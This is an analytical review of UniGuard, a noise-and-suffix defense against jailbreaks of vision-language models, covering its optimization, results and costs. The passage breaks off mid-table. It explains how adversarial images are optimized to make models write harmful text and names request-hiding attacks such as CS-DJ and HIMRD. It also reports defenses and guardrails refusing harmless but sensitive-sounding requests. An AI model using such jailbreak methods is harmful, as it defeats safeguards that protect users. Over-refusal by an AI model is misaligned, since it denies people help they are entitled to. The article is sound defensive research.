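# UniGuard: optimized image noise and text suffixes against jailbreaks of vision-language models

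## What is UniGuard, and how are its image noise and text suffix made?

UniGuard is a defense for vision-language models, which are language models that accept both images and text. It adds a fixed pattern of pixel changes, the image noise, to every incoming image and appends a short, fixed piece of text, the text suffix, to every prompt. Together, these additions should make the model less likely to write something harmful, without changing its weights.

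Developers train their models to refuse requests for things like hate speech or help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Most early jailbreaks were text that relied on tricks such as role-play and distraction. If a model also accepts images, an attacker can use a computer to adjust a picture's pixels thousands of times until the model misbehaves. The result is called an adversarial image. UniGuard mainly targets this kind of attack. In one test on LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, its image noise and text suffix cut the share of successful attacks from about 74% to about 20%.

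Oh, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the defense in *UniGuard*, which they first posted on the preprint server arXiv in November 2024 and revised early in 2025. Sejoon Oh, the lead author, works at Netflix, and the coauthors are from Georgia Tech. The project looks like university work, because Oh (2026) lists it in a CV under a research post at Georgia Tech that ended in May 2024, just before the move to Netflix. In December 2024 Oh announced that the Deployable AI workshop at AAAI, a large AI conference, had accepted the paper. The workshop met in early March 2025 and published no proceedings, so the two arXiv versions are the main record of the method. ICML, a machine-learning conference, also lists *UniGuard* for 2025, with the revised abstract and a link to the code.

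### Why pixels can jailbreak a language model

A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called an embedding. An image has no tokens, so a vision-language model uses a vision encoder to convert the image into lists of numbers and a connector to map those into the same space as the token embeddings. The language model then processes the image much as it would process words in the prompt. MiniGPT-4, an open model from 2023, uses 32 token positions for an image, while LLaVA 1.5 uses 576.

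Every stage between the pixels and the output is a smooth function, so anyone with the model's weights can compute whether slightly brightening any given pixel would make a chosen sentence more or less probable as the model's answer. This doesn't work for words, because there is no token a little way from "cat" in the direction of "dog". There are also far more possible images than word sequences of the same length in the model's input. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 10 to the power 362,507 different images can fill the 32 positions an image takes up in MiniGPT-4's input. Words from a 10,000-word dictionary can fill the same positions in 10 to the power 128 ways.

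Qi and colleagues used that room for an attack. They collected 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humanity in general, and optimized an image to make an open model as likely as possible to write them. The image also made the model more likely to comply with other harmful requests, although the attackers had not optimized it for that. With an ordinary picture in the prompt, MiniGPT-4 refused a request for help with a murder in 70% of sampled answers. With the optimized picture, it complied in 78%.

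Qi and colleagues' explanation draws on prompt tuning, which optimizes part of a model's input instead of its weights and gets much of the effect of retraining. A few dozen examples can be enough to move the model into a different mode of behavior, in this case a harmful one. In the conference version, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) add that OpenAI cited the work in its safety documentation for GPT-4V and put mitigations in place. However, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* that images optimized on one model transfer poorly to others.

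UniGuard rests on the hope that an optimized input can also move a model the other way.

### The image noise

Written out, the attack picks an image x so as to minimize

Σ −log p(y | x)

where the sum runs over the 66 sentences y, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model, given x, writes exactly y. Because of the minus sign, a small sum means a large probability. UniGuard's authors drop the minus sign. They pick a noise pattern v so as to minimize

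Σ log p(c | q, x′ + v), with every entry of v between −ε and +ε

Here c is a harmful sentence from a training list, and the sum runs over the whole list. The system prompt, q, is the standing instructions that come before the user's message. The image x′ is adversarial, and x′ + v is that image with the noise added. The noise bound, ε, is the most that the noise may change any pixel, as a fraction of the full brightness range.

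A model writes a sentence token by token, and the probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, a harmful answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.4, and the natural logarithm of 0.4 is about −0.9. If a noise pattern lowers the token probabilities to 0.05 and 0.4, the answer's probability falls to 0.02 and its logarithm to about −3.9, which improves the sum by about 3.

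For the list of harmful sentences, Oh and colleagues took 574 strings from AdvBench, a collection of harmful text that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023 for research on jailbreaks. For x′ they used a single adversarial image, so the noise added to every user's picture comes from training on only one picture. Qi and colleagues had already shown that one optimized image can work across a wide range of instructions, but the defense needs its noise to generalize similarly across images.

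The optimizer is projected gradient descent, the same standard algorithm that Qi and colleagues used. One round goes like this:

1. Add the current noise to the adversarial image and compute the log-probabilities of a batch of eight harmful strings.
2. Work backwards through the language model, the connector and the vision encoder to get the gradient. It shows, for each color value of each pixel, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the sum.
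3. Move every color value by 1/255, a single brightness level, in the direction that lowers the sum.
4. Wherever the noise now exceeds ε, set it back to ε. This is the "projection".

For example, suppose a pixel has a red value of 120 on a scale from 0 to 255, and its noise starts at zero. With ε = 64/255, the noise can change that value by up to 64 levels, about a quarter of the brightness range. The gradient is positive, which means more red would make the harmful strings more probable, so the first step takes the noise to −1 and the red value to 119. If the gradient keeps its sign, after 64 steps the noise is −64 and the red value is 56. The next step would take the noise to −65, but the projection returns it to −64. If the gradient later changes sign, the red value rises by one level per step, up to a maximum of 184. In a darker pixel with a red value of 30, the noise can lower the value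 by at most 30 levels, because brightness can't go below zero.

UniGuard's noise may change each pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, which is a lot by the standards of this literature. Researchers distinguish constrained attacks, which may change each pixel of a normal picture only a little, from unconstrained ones, which may set pixels to any value. In Qi and colleagues' best-known example, a constrained attack on a photograph of a panda could change each pixel by at most 16/255. UniGuard's limit is four times as high.

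UniGuard reports a run of 5,000 epochs. An epoch normally means one pass through all the training data, and 574 strings in batches of eight make 72 batches, so 5,000 epochs would come to 360,000 steps. But Qi and colleagues ran their attack for 5,000 iterations, also with batches of eight, and UniGuard follows their setup so closely that its "epochs" may well be single steps. In that case the optimizer used each string about 70 times. Either way, the run is much longer than the 64 steps that take a color value from zero to its limit, so the bound limits the noise, not the length of the run.

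That matters because the objective has no term for helpfulness, such as a reward for keeping answers to harmless questions unchanged. The sum contains only harmful sentences, so a noise pattern that ruined the model's ability to describe a photograph would still score well if it made the 574 strings less likely.

Flipping the sign makes this worse because it leaves the objective without a limit. The attack raises a log-probability, which cannot go above 0 because a probability cannot exceed 1. UniGuard lowers the log-probability, which can fall forever as the probability approaches 0. Lowering a string's probability from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶ counts exactly as much as lowering it from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁵, so an optimizer can keep improving the objective indefinitely through changes like the second, which make no practical difference.

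An attacker who raises the probability of 66 hateful sentences specifies fairly well what the model should do, whereas a defender who lowers the probability of 574 sentences specifies only what it should not do. The probability taken from those sentences may shift to refusals, as hoped, but it may also shift to harmful sentences that are not on the list, or to nonsense. The sum does not distinguish between these outcomes, so experiments are needed to tell whether the noise makes the model behave safely in general. The paper reports a trade-off between less toxic output and model performance. Within the method, only ε controls this trade-off, since a smaller bound preserves the image better but limits the noise's effect.

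### The text suffix

UniGuard (O) uses a machine-optimized text suffix, while UniGuard (P) uses a plain English sentence as its suffix.

The optimized suffix, like the noise, is meant to make the harmful strings improbable, but it consists of tokens, which can't be changed in small steps. UniGuard therefore searches by substituting tokens, using a method modeled on AutoPrompt, which Taylor Shin and colleagues published in 2020. The search starts with random tokens, 16 in the main example. At a given position, it computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the current token's embedding. It uses this gradient to estimate, with little computation, how the sum would change if any other token in the vocabulary took that place. It then ranks the vocabulary by this estimate and keeps the 100 most promising replacements.

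The search then tests each of the 100 candidates by computing the model's actual probabilities with the new token in place. This is necessary because the estimate assumes that the sum changes linearly between one embedding and the next, which is reasonable for a tiny move but much less so for a jump from one word to another. The search keeps the best candidate, moves to the next position, and starts over after the last one.

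Sixteen positions with 100 candidates each make 1,600 trials per epoch, or 160,000 over the 100 epochs of the search. The ranking keeps this feasible, since LLaVA's language model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and trying every one at every position would take 512,000 trials per epoch. Even so, the text suffix takes more computation than the image noise. When Qi and colleagues built a text version of their attack with AutoPrompt's algorithm, it needed roughly 12 times the computation of the image version. UniGuard also tests a suffix of 32 tokens, which doubles the number of trials.

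The resulting string of tokens may not make sense to a human reader. It is also specific to the model used to produce it, because another model may split the same string into different tokens and will have different embeddings.

UniGuard (P) instead uses the suffix "DO NOT include harmful content in your response", which needs no optimization and can be used with any model that follows English instructions. It also helps test whether optimizing the text is worthwhile. If this eight-word sentence works about as well as the suffix produced by 160,000 trials, then the optimization added little.

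### One after the other

In the abstract of the revised version, the authors describe *UniGuard* as a guardrail that "jointly considers the unimodal and cross-modal harmful signals", meaning harm in the image or text alone and harm that arises from their combination. The optimization itself is not joint, because the authors finalize the noise before they search for the suffix. A joint procedure would adjust both against the same sum, or at least alternate between them, so that each could make up for what the other misses.

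Versions 1 and 2 of the paper differ on how much the suffix search takes the image into account. According to version 1, the search used no image tokens, so the suffix comes from text alone and is first combined with the image noise when someone runs the finished system. In version 2, the formula for the suffix includes the image among its conditions, which would let the search find tokens that work well with an image present.

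These are different experiments that would normally yield different suffixes, yet the results for UniGuard (O) on MiniGPT-4 are the same in both versions to the second decimal place. Most likely, the description changed and the suffix did not. It is harder to tell which description fits that suffix, but two points favor version 1. Including LLaVA 1.5's 576 image positions in each of the 160,000 trials would have taken many times more computation than using a short text prompt. Version 1 is also more specific, and people seldom write that they left something out when they had included it. If version 1 is right, any benefit from combining the noise and the suffix is fortunate, because they were optimized separately, and optimizing them jointly might work better.

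### What happens to a request

Once the noise and suffix have been made, UniGuard applies them to each picture and question a user sends. It resizes the picture to match the noise pattern, adds the noise value by value, and puts the suffix after the question. The model then answers as it would any other prompt. UniGuard doesn't check whether a request looks suspicious, so a holiday photograph gets the same treatment as an adversarial image.

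UniGuard requires only one extra addition per color value and a handful of extra tokens for each request. Some other defenses clean each image with a diffusion model, which takes many passes, or run several altered copies of the prompt and combine the answers. *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, a CVPR 2026 paper, describes training the model itself against adversarial noise, which requires access to the weights and a new round of training for each model. UniGuard's operator needs access to weights only once, to optimize the noise and suffix. The operator can do this on an open model and then add the noise and suffix to the inputs of a closed one, as the UniGuard paper does with GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. The same noise and suffix are used for every user and request, and the method assumes that attackers do not know them.

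## How far does it cut jailbreaks, on LLaVA and on other models?

Oh and colleagues test UniGuard by giving a model an adversarial image and the start of a sentence, then scoring what the model writes next. They make the images with Qi and colleagues' attack and exclude the one they used to optimize the noise, so the test images are new but all come from the same method. The sentence beginnings come from RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset of 100,000 web sentences for studying how easily language models produce toxic text. Qi and colleagues used its "challenging" subset, 1,225 beginnings that often draw toxic continuations even without an attack, and Oh and colleagues appear to use the same subset. These prompts are provocative, but they aren't role-play-style text jailbreaks, so the main tests challenge the image side of the defense much more than the text side.

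### What counts as a successful attack

The scores come from Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that rates text from 0 to 1 on several attributes. An attack counts as successful if the output scores above 0.5 on any of five attributes: toxicity, identity attack, threat, profanity and sexually explicit content.

Perspective scores measure toxic wording, not compliance with dangerous requests. Jigsaw defines toxicity roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. Polite, accurate instructions for making a bomb would probably count as a failed attack, as would gibberish, while a single swear word could count as a success. An appendix to version 2 uses harmful instructions from a safety dataset called VLGuard, but the main results all use Perspective scores.

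*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study the tool. It is most critical of work that sets out to study hate speech or the safety of language models but measures toxicity without acknowledging the difference. It also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. That is roughly 125 tokens of English. UniGuard's tests allow outputs of between 128 and 1,024 tokens, so a long answer could turn toxic after that point and still count as safe.

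Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but only groups that already have access can repeat UniGuard's measurements. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February, and the service stays active until December 31.

Rescoring the same outputs may give different numbers, because Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model over the years, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and found 11,676 toxic prompts, compared with 21,744 in the original scoring of the same texts. UniGuard's percentages are therefore more useful for comparing defenses within the paper than for comparing its results with those of other papers.

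### Results on LLaVA 1.5

Under unconstrained attack, LLaVA 1.5 gave these results:

| Defense | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.61 |
| SmoothLLM (several altered copies of the prompt) | 77.86 |
| DiffPure (cleaning the image with a diffusion model) | 40.42 |
| Blur | 39.03 |
| Image compression | 37.70 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 33.42 |
| UniGuard (P) | 25.69 |
| UniGuard (O) | 25.17 |

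Against unconstrained attacks, UniGuard stops more than two thirds of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, though about one attempt in four still gets through. Constrained attacks are somewhat weaker, succeeding 73.73% of the time without a defense. UniGuard (O) lowers this rate to 19.95% and UniGuard (P) to 21.52%, while DiffPure, the best alternative, lowers it to 30.27%. SmoothLLM does badly against both kinds of attack, as expected, since it alters only the text, not the adversarial image.

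Oh and colleagues put UniGuard's lead over the best baseline at 12%, based on the 12.5-percentage-point gap between UniGuard (O) and image compression. That figure dates from version 1, which had no VLGuard row. Version 2 adds VLGuard, and UniGuard's lead over it is about 8 points. This is still a clear difference, and UniGuard needs no fine-tuning. A small concern is that Oh and colleagues may have scored the VLGuard outputs months after the others, possibly with a different version of Perspective.

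The half-point difference between UniGuard (O) and UniGuard (P) isn't evidence that either is better, because with around 1,200 prompts, chance alone can easily move a rate near 25% by a point or two. Qi and colleagues ran each test three times and reported the spread, but UniGuard's tables give only one figure per defense.

### Where the gain comes from

The paper's ablation tests remove one part of the method at a time. With the image noise alone, the attack success rate is 38.78% at the usual noise bound of 64/255 and 53.67% at half that bound. Blurring, which averages each pixel with its neighbors, gets 39.03%, and compression gets 37.70%. At the usual bound, the noise does about as well as blurring, although it took thousands of optimization steps to produce.

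Four very different treatments (optimized noise, blur, compression and a diffusion model) all end up between 37% and 41%, which looks like a floor. The most likely explanation is that each mostly disables the adversarial image, and that the remaining toxic outputs come from the text prompts, which no change to the image can fix.

Qi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With an ordinary picture and no attack, MiniGPT-4 produced toxic text for 34.8% of the prompts, and InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model, did so for 34.2%. An unconstrained adversarial image raised MiniGPT-4's rate to 66.0%, and DiffPure brought it back to between 31% and 34%, about the rate without an attack. Both models use Vicuna, an open language model, and LLaVA 1.5 uses a later version of it. But the rate without an attack depends on the language model. It was only 9.2% for an earlier LLaVA that Qi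 and colleagues tested, which used the more heavily safety-trained LLaMA-2-Chat. Running LLaVA 1.5 on ordinary photographs with no defense would show its own rate without an attack, but UniGuard's main tables don't include this test.

If the text limits how far image treatments can lower the attack success rate, a defense should treat the text too, and UniGuard gains its advantage by doing so. Used alone, its plain English sentence lowers the rate only from 81.61% to 67.36%, which removes about a sixth of the successful attacks. Added to the noise, the sentence lowers the rate from 38.78% to 25.69%, which removes about a third of those that remained. Perhaps an adversarial image makes the model less likely to follow a request to behave, and the noise weakens that effect.

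On its own, the machine-optimized suffix lowers the rate more than the plain eight-word English sentence does. It brings the rate down to 56.21% with 16 tokens and 60.24% with 32, so doubling its length didn't help. Its 11-point advantage over the sentence disappears when the image noise is added, so the long search for a suffix then gives LLaVA 1.5 no extra protection by this measure.

Oh and colleagues report no test of blur or compression together with the plain sentence, so it is also unclear whether the noise needs to be optimized. If the sentence removed a third of the remaining attacks there too, as it does with the noise, blur plus the sentence would come out at about 26% and compression plus the sentence at about 25%, level with UniGuard. A programmer could build either in minutes, without access to a model's weights. The results might be worse if the optimized noise makes the sentence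 more effective in a way that blur doesn't. Until someone runs the comparison, the ablation supports combining an image treatment with a text instruction but gives no particular reason to optimize the noise.

### Transfer to other open models

UniGuard's authors reused the noise and suffix from LLaVA 1.5 on other models. Under unconstrained attack, the success rates (%) on two open models were:

| Defense | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
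|---|---|---|
| None | 37.20 | 59.80 |
| DiffPure | 41.32 | 68.31 |
| Blur | 38.92 | 69.31 |
| Image compression | 35.21 | 69.22 |
| SmoothLLM | 28.78 | 59.26 |
| UniGuard (O) | 24.98 | 59.35 |
| UniGuard (P) | 25.88 | 43.79 |

On MiniGPT-4, both versions of UniGuard help. Oh and colleagues report a 13.2% improvement over the best baseline, SmoothLLM. This figure is relative, unlike the 12% on LLaVA, and corresponds to a lead of 3.8 percentage points. On InstructBLIP, UniGuard (O) has no effect, while UniGuard (P) blocks about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

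The results under constrained attack are similar. On MiniGPT-4, the rate falls from 41.77% to 25.94% with UniGuard (O) and 21.02% with UniGuard (P). On InstructBLIP, it falls from 58.47% to 52.34% with UniGuard (O) and 41.03% with UniGuard (P). SmoothLLM, at 49.72%, again does slightly better than UniGuard (O). The plain sentence in UniGuard (P) does better than the optimized suffix in three of these four comparisons, two of them by more than 10 points, and is less than one point worse in the fourth. That fits with the optimized suffix being specific to LLaVA.

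The paper doesn't specify whether the adversarial images in these tests were optimized on the model under test or carried over from LLaVA. This affects how much we can learn from the tests about image jailbreaks, because an image optimized on LLaVA may have little effect as an attack on another model.

The adversarial images used on MiniGPT-4 appear to have been made on a different model. The undefended rate of 37.20% is barely above the 34.8% that Qi and colleagues measured on MiniGPT-4 with an ordinary picture, and far below the 66.0% they got with an unconstrained image made on MiniGPT-4 itself. When they reused unconstrained images made on their LLaVA, the rate was 31.5%, no higher than with the ordinary picture. Blur, compression and DiffPure also make little difference in UniGuard's test, as would be expected if the images contained no working attack. Comparisons across papers are rough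 because versions of Perspective differ, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points. UniGuard's result on MiniGPT-4 therefore probably reflects how it handles toxic text prompts.

The InstructBLIP results are harder to interpret. The undefended rate of 59.80% is well above the 34.2% that Qi and colleagues found without an attack, and close to the 55.7% they got with unconstrained adversarial images made on InstructBLIP. This suggests that the attack worked. But all three image-cleaning defenses raise the rate by about 9 points, when they should lower it if the adversarial pixels were causing the toxic output. Something else about the setup may have pushed the rate up.

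Independent work gives good reason to doubt that images optimized on LLaVA would jailbreak the other models. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models. An image optimized on one model always jailbroke that model and did almost nothing to the others, even when the models shared a vision encoder or a language model. An image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but failed on the rest.

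The attack images transferred only between very similar models. In one experiment, four models started from identical parts and differed only in whether they had received some extra training data. An image made on the first raised the harmfulness of the others' answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. An image made by attacking eight similarly close models together worked almost fully on a ninth. But images did not transfer at all between two models that differed in how their connector had been trained.

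Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter test than UniGuard's, having another model, Claude 3 Opus, judge whether an answer was both harmful and useful to the person asking. They acknowledge that Qi and colleagues' images raised toxicity on other models without fully jailbreaking them. In 2026 Cui and colleagues produced images that do transfer to other models, by restricting the optimization and changing its objective so that the image is less closely fitted to the model used to make it.

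The transfer problem applies to the defense as well as the attack, because UniGuard's noise comes from the same kind of optimization as the images that failed to transfer, run through LLaVA's vision encoder and connector. MiniGPT-4 has a different encoder, and InstructBLIP connects its encoder to the language model differently. On a new model, the noise might still disrupt an adversarial image simply because strong noise disturbs any delicate pattern of pixels, but blurring the image can do that too.

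Oh and colleagues didn't test the noise alone on these models, so we don't know how well it transfers by itself. On InstructBLIP, both versions of UniGuard use the same noise, and the version with the optimized suffix doesn't reduce jailbreaks. This suggests that the noise doesn't help there either, unless the suffix does harm that cancels out the noise's benefit, and that the 16-point improvement with UniGuard (P) comes from the English sentence.

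### GPT-4o and Gemini Pro

The paper also tests two closed models and shows the results in a bar chart, without a table. The OpenAI model is called GPT-4V in version 1 of the paper and GPT-4o in version 2. These are different models, but both versions describe the same outcome, so it isn't clear which one was tested.

OpenAI's own filter blocked about 30% of the adversarial prompts before the model answered, and about 10% of the rest led to toxic output, so roughly 7% of all attempts succeeded with no added defense. That leaves UniGuard little to improve, but Oh and colleagues report that it still lowered the rate.

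The researchers switched off Google's adjustable safety filter for Gemini Pro, and the attacks then succeeded more often. They describe a marked improvement with UniGuard (P). This shows that the additions can help a closed model with its filter off, though most people don't encounter Gemini that way. The researchers couldn't have optimized adversarial images directly on either model because the weights of both are secret, so the toxic prompts may again account for most of the attacks' success. They didn't run blur, compression or the other baselines on these two models, citing limited resources. They also didn't try the English sentence without the noise, which would have been the easiest test to run.

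## What does it cost in helpfulness?

UniGuard changes every request, and nearly all requests to an ordinary service are harmless, so the loss in helpfulness mostly affects people who aren't attacking anything. In a summary for the AAAI workshop, Oh and colleagues promise "strong resistance with low utility cost", based on two tests of how well LLaVA 1.5 answers questions about pictures. Neither test includes harmless requests that sound sensitive, and a later independent test found by far the largest loss on those.

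### Accuracy on ordinary picture questions

The first test uses A-OKVQA, a dataset of questions that require both looking at a photograph and knowing something about the world. LLaVA 1.5 answered 1,000 of them with each defense in place:

| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| UniGuard (O) | 0.818 |
| Fine-tuning on VLGuard | 0.807 |
| Blur | 0.801 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.795 |
| Image compression | 0.781 |
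| UniGuard (P) | 0.772 |
| DiffPure | 0.412 |

Out of 1,000 questions, the model got two fewer right with UniGuard (O) than with no defense, and 48 fewer with UniGuard (P). A gap of one or two percentage points could easily be chance, especially as the researchers used a fairly random sampling setting for harmless prompts, so the test can't reliably rank UniGuard (O), VLGuard and blur. The loss with UniGuard (P) is probably real, and the loss with DiffPure is large enough that it would rule out most uses.

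Oh and colleagues give UniGuard's losses as 0.2% and 5.9%. These are relative losses, since 0.048 is 5.9% of 0.820. In percentage points, the losses are 0.2 and 4.8. Oh and colleagues compare the relative losses with a safety gain of 50 to 55%, which is in percentage points, and conclude that the gain far outweighs the loss.

That comparison doesn't account for how rare attacks may be. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 requests, UniGuard (P) would stop about 56 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. If the other 99,900 requests resemble A-OKVQA questions, it would also reduce the number of correct answers by about 4,800, or 86 for each attack it stops. UniGuard (O) would reduce it by about 200. Stopping an attack may well be worth 86 wrong answers about photographs, but that depends on the service.

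### Why does the plain sentence do worse?

The plain sentence in UniGuard (P) is the most likely cause of the lost accuracy, because UniGuard (O), which has both the image noise and the optimized suffix, loses almost none. The sentence may make the model hedge where the benchmark expects a short, definite answer. Oh and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the noise, which may hide important details, and to the optimized suffix, which may confuse the model, but this explanation doesn't fit their own results well.

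Position could explain part of the gap if the optimized suffix came before the question and the plain sentence came after it. UniGuard normally puts the suffix after the user's text, but the paper allows other positions, such as before the question, and says this might help with harmless question answering. It doesn't specify which position the A-OKVQA test used, or whether both variants used the same one.

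If both came before the question, the sentence is still the most likely cause, but the 0.818 would have been measured with a different arrangement from the one in the safety tests. An operator can choose a position for each type of task, but can't use one position for attacks and another for harmless questions, because UniGuard doesn't distinguish between them.

### The noise bound

The second test, MM-Vet, covers six skills: recognizing what is in an image, reading text in it, using outside knowledge, generating language, judging spatial relations and doing math. The paper shows the results only in charts, without printed values. According to Oh and colleagues, accuracy falls little at noise bounds of 16/255 and 32/255, and it falls most in recognition and language generation. They also tested the larger, 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 at 32/255 and found scores comparable to those without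 UniGuard.

A loss in recognition is to be expected from noise that covers up details. The loss in language generation is useful to know about because A-OKVQA's short answers would hardly reveal it.

Oh and colleagues warn that a noise bound of 64/255 may hurt performance on harmless tasks. Version 1 of the paper used and recommended that bound anyway. Version 2 recommends 32/255 as a balance between safety and accuracy, but its headline attack success rates are the same as in version 1. A different noise pattern would almost certainly have produced different rates, so the figure of about 25% on LLaVA 1.5 was very likely measured at 64/255.

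The choice of bound matters a lot for safety. In the ablation tests, halving it to 32/255 raised the share of attacks that got past the noise from 39% to about 54%. Oh and colleagues also plot the complete defense's performance at each bound, again without printing the values. They describe the attacks in that chart as unconstrained in the text but as constrained in the caption.

In the ablation at 64/255, adding either suffix stops about a third of the attacks that get past the noise. If the same holds at 32/255, a rough estimate is that 35% of attacks would succeed against the complete defense. That is slightly worse than fine-tuning on VLGuard and only a little better than image compression. An operator who follows version 2's advice may therefore keep most of the model's accuracy but lose UniGuard's lead over simpler defenses. The A-OKVQA table in version 2 doesn't state its noise bound,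 so it doesn't show whether UniGuard achieves high accuracy and its best safety figure at the same bound.

### Softened answers

In the paper's opening illustration, UniGuard turns a guide to destroying humanity into an apology and a refusal. The paper's two sample answers show a milder effect. In one, the undefended model swears and writes that everyone is racist in some way, while the defended model writes that everyone has biases. In the other, the undefended model describes a Valentine's Day as a "total bummer", and the defended model describes it as a "tough holiday". Both defended answers follow the undefended ones closely, and neither refuses to continue the text.

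For a customer service bot, this is probably an improvement. For a novelist who wants an angry character, or a translator working on an insulting letter, it's a worse answer, and the change is harder to notice than a refusal. Version 1 acknowledges that overly restrictive filters could hinder satire and artistic expression. The paper doesn't count how often UniGuard softens an answer, refuses or produces nonsense, and two examples are too few to estimate this.

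The paper does report perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Low perplexity usually indicates fluent writing, although dull or repetitive text can also score low. For UniGuard (O) under unconstrained attack, version 1 of the paper gives a perplexity of 61.6 in one table and 6.16 in another, and version 2 gives 6.16. The undefended model scores 21.84, so 61.6 would mean that UniGuard (O) makes the output much less fluent, while 6.16 would mean that it makes the output more fluent.

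Oh and colleagues write that the optimized suffix reduces fluency. A perplexity of 61.6 would fit that well, but 6.16 is also higher than the 4.90 for UniGuard (P), so we can't tell from this which figure is the misprint. Other perplexity figures are erratic too. With the image noise alone, perplexity is 93.2 at 32/255 and 5.04 at 64/255, which would mean that doubling the noise made the writing far more fluent. I wouldn't base a choice between the two suffixes on these numbers.

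### Harmless requests that sound sensitive

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or spoiling the answer to it. The best evidence on this comes from Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, a paper presented at ICML in July 2026. It introduces FlowGuard, a competing defense that looks for suspicious differences between a model's predictions from the text, the image and both together. The comparison also includes Llama Guard 4, a separate model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. These are the average accuracies (%) over five runs:

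| Test | No defense | UniGuard's sentence | Llama Guard 4 | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (ordinary picture questions) | 79.4 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 56.2 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 53.8 |
| MOSSBench (harmless requests that sound sensitive) | 82.1 | 65.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |

Yeon and colleagues label the second column of results "UniGuard", but their appendix describes only appending the plain sentence to each question, with no image noise. The results therefore show only how the sentence affects helpfulness, not what would happen if UniGuard also added noise to VizWiz photographs, many of which are already blurry or badly framed.

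On the two sets of ordinary questions, the sentence lowers scores by about one percentage point, less than FlowGuard does. This makes UniGuard (P)'s 4.8-point loss on A-OKVQA harder to explain, since a one-point loss from the sentence and almost none from the noise should add up to far less. The datasets differ, though, and the sentence may do more damage when the image is also noisy. Testing the noise and the sentence separately on A-OKVQA would help, but the paper's ablation tests only measure safety and fluency.

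On MOSSBench, adding the sentence lowers the model's accuracy by 16.7 points, or about a fifth. Results varied by only about two points between runs, so chance can't explain the drop. Yeon and colleagues attribute it to over-defensiveness, where the model refuses a safe question because it contains sensitive words. They had an interest in showing UniGuard at a disadvantage, but they also report that UniGuard beats their own method on both sets of ordinary questions, which makes the MOSSBench result more believable.

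A model could do very well on a benchmark of ordinary picture questions and still refuse every harmless question whose answer might look harmful. UniGuard's sentence tells the model to leave out harmful content, and the model has to judge what counts as harmful. No plausible answer to a question about the color of a bus would seem harmful. But if someone photographs a wasps' nest and asks how to kill the wasps, a good answer involves poison and killing, and an overcautious model may refuse.

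Other guardrails show the same pattern. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, which block requests based on their text. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests, but it also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless ones selected to be difficult. The gap between its block rates for harmful and harmless requests was therefore 87 percentage points with the ordinary requests and 22 with the difficult ones. For Llama Guard 3, the gap shrank only from 80 points to 71, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the guardrail.

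UniGuard's safety tests can't detect over-refusal either. A polite refusal contains no toxic wording, so Perspective API would score it as safe. If UniGuard made a model refuse more often in general, its attack success rate would fall, which would count as better safety, while its A-OKVQA accuracy might hardly change. Oh and colleagues report no test on harmless but sensitive requests, and Yeon and colleagues tested only the sentence, so neither paper shows how much over-refusal the image noise or the optimized suffix causes.

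### Computing cost

UniGuard needs gradients only to optimize the noise and suffix, which Oh and colleagues did on a server with five Nvidia A100 GPUs. After that, it adds so little computation to each request that the delay should be far too short for a user to notice.

Yeon and colleagues nevertheless measured 1.1 seconds per request for UniGuard, even though they excluded the time the model takes to generate its answer. FlowGuard took 1.3 seconds, including three runs of the model, and Llama Guard 4 took 2.3. MirrorCheck and CIDER, which use diffusion models to re-create images, took 4.5 and 8.5 seconds. It makes sense that UniGuard was fastest, but Yeon and colleagues don't explain how appending one sentence could take more than a second. The figure may include work the model would do without UniGuard, such as processing the image and the question.

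## Does it hold against newer attacks and attackers who know the defense?

Oh and colleagues tested UniGuard mainly on adversarial images made with one method by attackers who didn't know about the defense. Researchers have since tested all or part of it against other attacks in two independent comparisons, with mixed results. Nobody appears to have published a test of the complete defense against attackers who know about it, but there is a simple argument that its image noise would protect very little against them.

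### Attacks that hide the request

An attacker doesn't need optimized pixels to misuse a vision-language model. Several attacks, most of them newer than UniGuard, hide a harmful request in a form that the model can work out but its safety training doesn't catch. Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, ran four of these attacks on GPT-4o with UniGuard and 12 other add-on defenses. These are some of the attack success rates (%):

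| Attack | No defense | UniGuard | AdaShield-S | MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ (distracts the model with many unrelated pictures) | 23.00 | 3.53 | 9.07 | 14.87 |
| HIMRD (splits the request between picture and text) | 12.87 | 3.87 | 1.40 | 3.73 |
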